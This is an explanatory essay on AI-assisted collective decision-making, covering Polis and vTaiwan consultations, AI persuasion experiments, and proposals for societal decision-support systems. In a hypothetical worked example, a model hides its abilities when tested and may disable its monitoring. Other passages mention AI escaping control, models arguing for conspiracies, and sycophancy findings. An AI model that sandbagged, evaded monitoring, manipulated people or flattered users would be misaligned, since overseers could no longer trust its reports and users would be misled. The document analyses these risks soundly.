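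The largest recent public trial in the United States used AI more cautiously. In early 2025 officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents how their area should develop over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people used Polis to cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. This suggests that residents agreed about more than national politics would suggest. But people agree more easily on a list of improvements than on a tax to fund them, and the trial left officials with over 2,000 popular ideas and no decision about which to pay for.

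### Changing minds one person at a time

An AI can also try to change what people believe, rather than look for statements they already accept. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Each then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. With some participants, the AI argued against the theory using evidence that addressed their reasons. With others, it discussed an unrelated topic. Arguing with the AI reduced belief in the theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

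That surprised many psychologists, who had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and would resist evidence. The AI was also accurate in this case. A professional fact-checker rated 99 percent of a sample of its claims as true. Still, most participants kept some belief in their theory. They had also agreed to a paid study, whereas a committed believer may never choose to argue with a chatbot.

The same ability can serve a political campaign. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talk with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded people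 mainly by presenting many factual claims.

The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to focus on giving information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of true ones, so the false claims may not have been what persuaded people.

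In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it, and told the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version without its usual safeguards increased belief about as much as it reduced it, and the standard version gave similar results. But telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theory, and a second conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

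AI dialogue is therefore useful for correcting beliefs only if somebody makes sure the AI is accurate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a related concern that strong persuasion could cause epistemic disruption. Developers can partly address this by requiring accuracy, and outsiders can help by checking claims. But checking is difficult because the conversations are private. A false claim in a private chat reaches one person and fact-checkers may never see it, whereas a false post on X is visible to anyone who might write a note about it.

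### Who takes part and who has to listen

Bridging can represent only the people who take part. By 2018 about 200,000 people had taken part in vTaiwan, most of them comfortable with technology. Join, a petition site run by the government, had nearly five million users out of a population of 23 million, and they were older and less technical. If a whole political camp stays away from a consultation, the software searches for agreement among the remaining factions, and the result may be mistaken for a national consensus.

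Selecting participants at random can solve this problem, but recruiting more of them does not. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited a random sample of citizens to discuss fake advertisements that used AI to impersonate celebrities. About 450 took part online, in small group discussions that AI helped to run and summarise. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. The fraud was already a national scandal, so the government might have acted without the discussion. Even so, the episode shows that a consultation can be fairly representative and quick when the government wants the result.

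Governments often don't want public recommendations, or don't have to use them. Jason Hsu, a legislator who helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Officials from the relevant agencies must take part in its consultations, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, but the government doesn't have to accept the recommendations. The petition platform Join has slightly more force. When a petition gets 5,000 signatures, a participating agency must reply point by point, although it can still refuse. This is a small burden on the government, and it at least forces officials to give reasons that citizens can challenge.

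Public consultations' lack of power would be a more serious problem for decisions about superhuman AI. Citizens might agree that companies should let independent experts test a model before release, but their agreement would not bind a company until a legislature acted, and it would not bind a foreign government. The online alcohol case also suggests that faster consultation may save little time. Participants agreed within a few weeks on rules that both merchants and child-protection groups could accept, but the bill failed because a new government wanted its own agenda.

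## Proposals for a decision-support system for humanity

A decision about superhuman AI has many parts, from checking the evidence to making sure that a rival keeps its promises, and forecasting tournaments, Community Notes and Polis each help with one of them. Several people have therefore proposed a decision-support system for a whole society, meaning tools and procedures that help people judge a situation and compare options but leave the decision to them. The proposals differ in what information they use, what the computers do with it, who makes the decision and who pays.

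### Engelbart and "collective IQ"

The oldest plan comes from Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In a talk transcribed in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Engelbart Colloquium at Stanford University*, he recalled choosing his life's work almost fifty years earlier, after realising that the world's problems were becoming more complex and urgent and that "we're gonna get swamped" unless people got better at dealing with them together.

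He called this ability "collective IQ". The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Boosting Collective IQ* defines it as a measure of how effectively a group, such as a company or the whole world, can address important challenges. It isn't a test score, and it is unrelated to the disputed finding that a single factor explains how well small groups perform.

Engelbart thought collective IQ depended mainly on how well a group records what it learns and puts it to use. Each group would keep a "dynamic knowledge repository", a shared and constantly updated store of its documents, discussions and current understanding. Common standards would let different organisations' repositories work together, with privacy barriers where needed. Computers would store, link and find material, while people would do most of the reasoning.

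Engelbart's plan for paying for this depends on the three kinds of work that the Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* describes. "A" work is whatever an organisation exists to do, such as making mousetraps or writing laws. "B" work improves how it does A, and "C" work improves how it does B. Organisations with quite different A work can have similar C work, so he wanted them to share the costs and results of C work.

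The benefits of C work compound slowly. Suppose that B work makes an organisation 3 percent more effective each year. After 20 years, it is 1.8 times as effective as at the start. If C work also raises the rate of improvement by a tenth each year, the organisation is 5.1 times as effective after 20 years. After only five years, though, the figures are 1.16 without C work and 1.20 with it. Engelbart complained in *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2002) that investment in innovation was short-sighted, and investors might neglect C work because its benefits take so long to appear. The plan would also have little time to produce benefits if the transition to superhuman AI took only a few years.

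Engelbart's laboratory built a working system called NLS, later renamed Augment. According to TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart*, he was among the first to build links between documents, outline processing and context-sensitive help. The Doug Engelbart Institute later supported a web-based prototype called HyperScope. Billions of people now use links and shared documents, but the worldwide network of repositories doesn't exist. Wikipedia, perhaps the closest thing to it, records what is already known and isn't designed to help anyone follow an unfinished decision.

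### The Millennium Project's futures system

The Millennium Project built the Global Futures Intelligence System, which is closer to a public service. The project's entry *The Global Futures Intelligence System*, published by the Buckminster Fuller Institute, describes it as a way for humanity to think together about the future. *The Millennium Project and its Global Futures Intelligence System*, from the Union of International Associations, quotes the project's definition of collective intelligence, in which people, software and data must all keep learning from feedback and produce knowledge in time for decisions.

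Subscribers paid yearly for access to regularly updated pages on 15 global challenges, more than 10,000 pages of research, a guide to 37 methods of studying the future, and Real-Time Delphi, software for consulting experts. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, a facilitator summarises their answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone senior. The real-time version has no separate rounds, so participants can see the group's current answers and revise their own at any time. This saves weeks, but the Zurich experiment on factual guesses suggests that seeing other people's answers can make a group more confident without making it more accurate.

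The Millennium Project's *Global Futures Intelligence System (GFIS)* now labels the system's features "historical". One weakness of the design was that no decision-maker had to use it. A minister who subscribed could read about the 15 challenges, but would still have had to work out from that material which specific policy to choose by a given date.

### Goertzel's global brain

Unlike Engelbart and the Millennium Project, who wanted computers to inform people, Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, wanted people to inform an AGI that would eventually be far more intelligent than they were. Both worked on OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. They doubt that anyone can guarantee that an AGI will be friendly to humans, so they look for ways to make friendliness more likely. One is to link the AGI closely to the "global brain", a term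 they borrow from the futurist Francis Heylighen for the system made up of people, computers, databases, phones and the internet.

The link would let the AGI learn ethics from a wide variety of people, for example by controlling characters in virtual worlds and getting feedback on its behaviour. It would also let people use the internet to work out which values they share, and developers would use those values to set the AGI's highest goals.

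Goertzel and Pitt want a "blend" of people's values that each side accepts because it keeps enough of what that side cares about, rather than an average of everybody's values. Their model is a method in which opponents explore possible futures together in detail, and which helped South Africans negotiate the end of apartheid. An AGI could moderate such discussions, or run a Delphi study with far more experts than a human facilitator could manage. It could also make routine political decisions based on profiles of citizens' beliefs, and ask people to take part directly when an issue is contentious.

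Some of this would be hard to do fairly. Goertzel and Pitt suggest giving more weight to feedback from people who are socially accepted, perhaps measured by how often others seek them out, but that would make popular people's morals count for more. They admit that social media encourages people to talk briefly and with those who already agree, and that better technology would have to be ready before the first powerful AGI. They also favour developing AGI sooner, before careless groups can rush ahead, which would leave less time to agree on the AGI's values.

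### Forethought's design sketches

The most detailed recent plan comes from Forethought, the Oxford research group behind *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The plan is a collection of separate tools, which Forethought sorted into five groups in February 2026. Most of the tools use AI to do work that people currently do slowly or not at all.

| Group | Proposed tools | Closest existing tool |
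|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics (working out together what is true) | Notes on any misleading content, warnings about manipulative wording, speakers' track records, honesty tests for AI, tracing of claims to their sources | Community Notes |
| "Angels-on-the-shoulder" (personal help with decisions) | Briefings, coaching, personalised learning, feeds that serve users' long-term wishes, warnings before a likely mistake | AI research assistants |
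| Strategic awareness | Forecasts on demand, automated scenario planning, analysis of public information about what powerful people and organisations are doing | AI forecasters |
| Coordination | Group facilitation, automated negotiation, introductions between people who could help each other | Polis, the Habermas Machine |
| Assurance and privacy | Cheap arbitration, confidential checks that people are keeping an agreement, continuous oversight of public institutions | Human auditors and arbitrators |

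The last group of proposals has the least support, but it might help in cases like that of Britain's Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of errors in its Horizon accounting system. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes that an oversight body's AI could compare an institution's public claims with its internal records as they came in, and alert a human to serious mismatches. Nobody would have to read most of the records, so the institution could keep legitimate secrets.

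Here is how the four plans compare.

| | What goes in | What is computed | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart | Documents, discussions and lessons from members' work | Links and searches | Each organisation | Organisations that share the cost |
| Millennium Project | Research, data and expert judgements | Summaries of experts' answers | Users | Subscribers |
| Goertzel and Pitt | People's values and feedback | A blend of values to guide an AGI | People at first, increasingly the AGI | Open-source developers |
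| Forethought | Public information, private wishes, confidential records | Forecasts, scenarios, draft agreements, audits | People, sometimes through AI delegates | Customers for some tools, ideally donors and governments for others |

Only Engelbart's plan and the Millennium Project's are strictly decision support throughout. Forethought would let people appeal AI arbitration to a human, but expects them to need this rarely and would let some judgments take effect automatically. If people came to accept such judgments without reading them, this could start to resemble the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

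### Should individuals become more intelligent instead?

Some people think that better tools won't be enough and that humans themselves need to become more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued for halting the development of superhuman AI and using the time to enhance human intelligence. A new idea usually occurs to one person, and no way of pooling people's thinking can produce an insight that none of them is capable of having. If aligning superhuman AI depends on insights that most people couldn't have, a few exceptional researchers might contribute more than a million well-organised ordinary ones.

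The available methods for raising intelligence are weak or slow. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Parents who use IVF can in principle choose the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that picking the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 points if geneticists became much better at predicting intelligence. Karavani and colleagues (2019) put the gain at about 2.5 points with the predictors they had. Gene editing in adults and brain implants might work faster, but nobody has used either to make healthy adults substantially more intelligent.

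The main problem with enhancing individuals is the time it would take. A child conceived in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that AI would probably match the world's human research effort within two decades. People who favour enhancement usually answer that governments should stop AI development for as long as necessary. But for a halt to last decades, rival governments would have to agree to it and be able to check that they were all keeping to it. The plan to enhance individuals therefore depends on people first using the intelligence they already have to cooperate better.

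Individuals can also become more capable by working closely with AI, an approach sometimes called "cyborgism". *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* contrasts this approach with tools for whole groups and considers the two complementary. Cyborgism does not require waiting for a new generation, but it would give the largest advantage to those with the best AI.

### One decision from start to finish

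Suppose a company is two months into training its largest model. In a routine test, an early version seems to hide some of its abilities when it detects that it is being tested. The board must decide whether to pause training while a rival in another country trains a similar model. A complete decision-support system would take the board through six steps.

The board needs to know whether the model is really hiding its abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of such models do, and that the test catches 80 percent of these but raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the rest. One alarm then means a 30 percent chance that the model is hiding its abilities. If an outside team runs a different, equally good test, a second alarm raises the chance to 77 percent, and an all-clear lowers it to 9 percent. The second result adds much less if the outside team copies the first test or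 has the same AI grade the answers. Outside testing is available now. Forethought's tool for tracing every claim in a briefing back to its source would help the board notice when two reports rest on one experiment.

"Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to forecast. Forethought describes a system that turns such a question into several precise ones, estimates a probability for each, and explains how the answers might differ from what the user wanted to know. One precise question might be whether testers will catch the model disabling its monitoring software within three months if training continues. AI forecasters already rival the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but a board deciding whether to pause training needs to compare what would happen under each choice, and AI systems for making such conditional forecasts are still prototypes.

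**Options.** The board could continue, pause alone, pause if the rival does, or carry on with a smaller model. Automated scenario planning would simulate each option hundreds of times. Language models would play the company, the rival and the governments, and another model, the "game master", would decide what followed from their choices. Analysts would then look for points where a small change altered the outcome. A basic version is feasible now and could suggest possibilities that the board had missed. But if the game master overestimates the rival's willingness to pause, it will do so in every simulation, so agreement between the simulations wouldn't show that they were right. Forethought accepts that scenarios are much harder to check than forecasts, and suggests testing the method on past events.

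**Consultation.** The company's engineers may know things that they won't say in front of their managers. In Forethought's sketch of "fast facilitation", an AI privately interviews three to 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, and proposes a next step for them to approve or criticise. The Habermas Machine is a prototype of this. Consulting the public takes longer. Even Taiwan's quick consultations took weeks, so the public would have more influence if it had already helped to set a general rule, such as requiring a company to pause whenever two independent tests find this kind of deception.

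**Negotiation.** The company may be willing to pause only if its rival does too. Under Forethought's plan, each side would tell its own AI delegate what it wanted, and a neutral AI mediator would hear both sides' private information and look for a deal without passing it on.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a mediator generally cannot secure every beneficial deal when each side alone knows what a deal is worth to it, unless an outsider provides a subsidy or the parties can be forced to take part. Each side has a reason to misstate that value to get better terms. Suppose the most the company would pay its rival to pause and the rival's cost of pausing are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Even the best possible procedure arranges a pause only when the company's maximum payment exceeds the rival's cost by at least 25. It misses 44 percent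 of the beneficial deals but loses only 16 percent of the total benefit, because the missed deals are the least valuable ones.

Forethought acknowledges that such theorems apply, and hopes to remove the incentive to lie in most cases. It also says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't yet possible, and that nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve its user's real interests. Delegates could start now with low-stakes negotiations, such as over the temperature of an office.

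**Verification.** Each side must be able to check that the other has stopped. Forethought proposes an AI auditor, hired by both companies, that would inspect all of one company's records, report to both on a few agreed questions, and then delete what it had seen. The audited company could feed it false records, so Forethought suggests developing systems that can tell real records from fake ones. Eventually the hardware might prove which program it was running, so that neither side had to trust whoever ran the auditor.

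Goertzel and Pitt thought that monitoring AGI research would be "next to impossible", because the research leaves fewer physical traces than a nuclear test. That was more plausible in 2012 than it is now, when companies train frontier models in a few enormous data centres that are easy to find. But an auditor would need to establish whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers with an old one, and that is still hard to tell from outside.

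| Step | Status in late 2026 | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Available | Tests whose errors are independent |
| Forecasts | Available for ordinary questions, prototype for "what if we pause?" | Reliable forecasts of what a decision would cause |
| Options | Prototype | A way to check the scenarios |
| Consultation | Available for general rules, prototype for urgent decisions | Speed, and a duty to act on the result |
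| Negotiation | Prototype for low stakes, idea for high stakes | Security, and delegates that people can trust |
| Verification | Idea | An auditor that a company can't deceive |

A joint pause needs all six steps to work. If each step has an independent 80 percent chance of working, the whole process has only a 26 percent chance. At 95 percent each, it has a 74 percent chance. A company prepared to pause alone does not need the last two steps, so the existing tools could already help a cautious board. They would help much less if the board agreed that the model was dangerous but feared that its rival would carry on.

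### The case for starting now

If AI is improving quickly, people could wait for a more advanced AI to build the missing parts. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some work, such as searching for new drugs by hand, but reject it for problems that will arise, and opportunities that will disappear, before AI can help.

One such opportunity is an agreement to share power. Competitors in a race to superintelligence could promise, before anyone knows who will win, that the winner will share the benefits. Suppose a competitor has a 20 percent chance of winning everything and values a share at its square root. A guaranteed fifth is then worth 0.45 to them, while the gamble is worth 0.20. Once someone has won, they no longer have a selfish reason to share, so a negotiation tool could help with this deal only if it arrived before the race ended.

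Officials also need time to learn to use a tool and to find out whether they can trust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after seeing smoke. Little would be lost if much of the preparation they recommend turned out to be unnecessary.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that a small speed-up could matter if it changes the order in which capabilities arrive. If a verification tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before a dangerous capability to two years after it, finishing the tool three months sooner raises its chance of arriving in time from 50 to 56 percent. People could speed up such tools by collecting training data, designing tests of how well the tools work, making them easier to use, or persuading AI companies to give them computing power. The article suggests that about 30 percent of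 people working on existential risk should already be doing this.

Qureshi (2025) makes a similar case in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, but wants only a few hundred more people to join the field at first. Qureshi warns that the field is immature and that some projects could do harm. The three endorsements are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because Qureshi's article draws heavily on the one from Forethought, where MacAskill works, and MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours.

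The most obvious objection is that companies will build these tools anyway. Qureshi partly agrees and recommends working on what the market neglects. A bank will pay for forecasts of share prices, but has less reason to pay for forecasts of how a treaty would affect AI safety. Much of the progress in AI forecasting since 2025 came from better general-purpose models, which supports the objection for general forecasting skill. The objection is weakest for verification, which needs a large investment before it works and benefits many people who won't pay for it, so Forethought sees a stronger case for governments and donors to fund it.

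The work might also speed up AI itself. Qureshi replies that its effect would be tiny compared with that of the billions companies already spend. If employing a few hundred people cost $100 million a year, that would be about 1/8,000 of the $785 billion that the six largest data-centre builders were expected to spend in 2026. If progress were proportional to spending, the work would advance AI by about an hour a year. But an inexpensive idea can have a large effect. Methods that make AI better at forecasting might also make it better at planning, which would help an AI trying to escape control. Qureshi therefore considers fact-checking a safer project than strategic planning or persuasion.

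### Plotters and cartels

Tools that help people cooperate will also help them cooperate in doing harm. Forethought mentions price-fixing, criminal gangs, coups, and AI companies that work together against everybody else. It therefore supports only "defence-favoured" coordination tools, which should help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. It says it isn't yet sure which tools qualify.

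Large groups have more to gain from easier communication. Five plotters form only ten pairs of people who need to understand each other, and they can easily meet in person. A thousand people who want to stop them form 499,500 pairs, so a public facilitation tool should help the larger group much more than the plotters.

Confidential verification is different, because conspirators mainly lack trust in one another. Companies that fix prices are each tempted to undercut the others in secret, which is one reason cartels break up. An auditor that could privately confirm that every company was keeping to the agreed price, and then delete the records, would solve this problem for a cartel. The same auditor could confirm that two AI companies had paused. Whether the parties are keeping an agreement doesn't show whether the agreement is good, so somebody outside it has to know that it exists and what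 it is for. For a pause in AI development, the companies could publish the agreement and keep only the evidence confidential.

Qureshi argues that few people intend serious harm, and that most bad decisions come from misunderstanding or from failing to find a deal that suits everyone. This is reasonable for everyday use, but less reassuring for rare disasters. Even if good uses outnumbered coups by a million to one, the harm from one coup could outweigh their benefits, particularly if its leaders controlled superhuman AI. Qureshi and Forethought both recommend giving as many people as possible access to the tools. That would help less if the tools work better with more computing power, since wealthy users could then buy better foresight than everyone else.

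Forethought also proposes "charter tech", which would search an institution's rules for ways to abuse them. A parliament could use it to find and close a loophole that allowed a president to rule by decree, but the president could use it to find the loophole first. The tool probably favours defence only if the parliament also has it and can change the rules quickly enough.

### Slow institutions

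Institutions might take so long to adopt the tools that building them sooner makes little difference. In the earlier example, finishing a verification tool three months sooner raised its chance of arriving in time by six percentage points. If governments then took a year to start using it, the chance would fall by 25 points.

Qureshi cites mRNA vaccines as a precedent. By the mid-2000s, researchers had shown that the underlying technology worked, but the first such vaccines reached the public only in late 2020. The example supports starting work early, since researchers could not have moved so fast in 2020 without the earlier research. It also suggests that urgent demand can end years of delay. An alarming AI incident might create similar demand for verification, but that demand would speed adoption only if somebody already had a working version.

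Forethought thinks a tool needs a champion inside the institution who will gain from it and is willing to risk their reputation on it. For example, the American intelligence agencies' prediction market was fairly accurate, but analysts had little reason to want it. Forethought suggests starting with people who already have the legal right to see the data. For instance, an American inspector general could use AI to check whether a department was withholding documents for valid reasons. An arbitration firm could have an AI judge the same disputes as its human arbitrators and compare the results, without giving the AI's verdicts any force.

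Such trials are sensible, but they would first provide experience with business disputes and office records. Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt these tools later than business does, although the stakes may be highest in diplomacy. A contributor to the discussion of *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory* points out that the strategy depends on AI advancing slowly enough for good tools to become cheap and widespread in time.

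### Following bad advice

The last objection is that people may make worse decisions when they use the tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

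A simple model produces the same pattern. Suppose a person answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 34 percent of questions. If the person overrules the AI in a third of those cases, chosen at random, the pair is right 83 percent of the time. If the person could always tell who was right, the pair would be right 97 percent of the time, so the benefit of combining them depends almost entirely on knowing when to trust the AI.

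The experiments in that analysis dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few used modern chatbots. Newer results are mixed, and many come from medicine. In a trial of 92 doctors by Goh and colleagues (2025), those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on managing difficult cases than those who could not, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 members of the British public to diagnose medical cases from descriptions. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the full description, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the answer. A minister asking an AI about an unfamiliar danger could easily make the same mistakes.

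Faulty advice clearly does harm. Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked doctors trained in using AI to diagnose a set of cases with a chatbot's recommendations. One group received only correct recommendations, and the other received deliberate errors in half of the cases. The first group scored 85 percent on average and the second 73 percent, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

Relying on good advice may also make people worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterward, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent. Other things may have changed over the same months, so the AI was not necessarily the cause. If the effect is real, it would matter most in a crisis, when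 a cyberattack or a loss of confidence might force officials to work without their usual tools.

People may also prefer advice that is worse for them. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, and that users rated flattering answers as better. Another comment on *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory* calls sycophancy probably the biggest barrier to using AI as a personal adviser. Better models may still be sycophantic if companies keep training them to please customers.

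Several precautions against relying too heavily on AI tools require little effort. Forethought recommends publishing where each tool performs well and badly, so that users know when to be sceptical. An institution could occasionally insert a known error into a tool's output to see whether staff notice. Staff could practise making decisions without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

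The hardest case is when one AI grades the alarming test, forecasts the consequences, runs the scenarios and drafts the agreement. A single blind spot could then mislead the board at all four steps, and each result would seem to confirm the others. The danger is greater if this AI is closely related to the model whose training the board might pause, because whatever made that model hide its abilities may also affect the AI's advice. A careful board would use models from different developers and have people check the evidence without AI before deciding whether to resume training.
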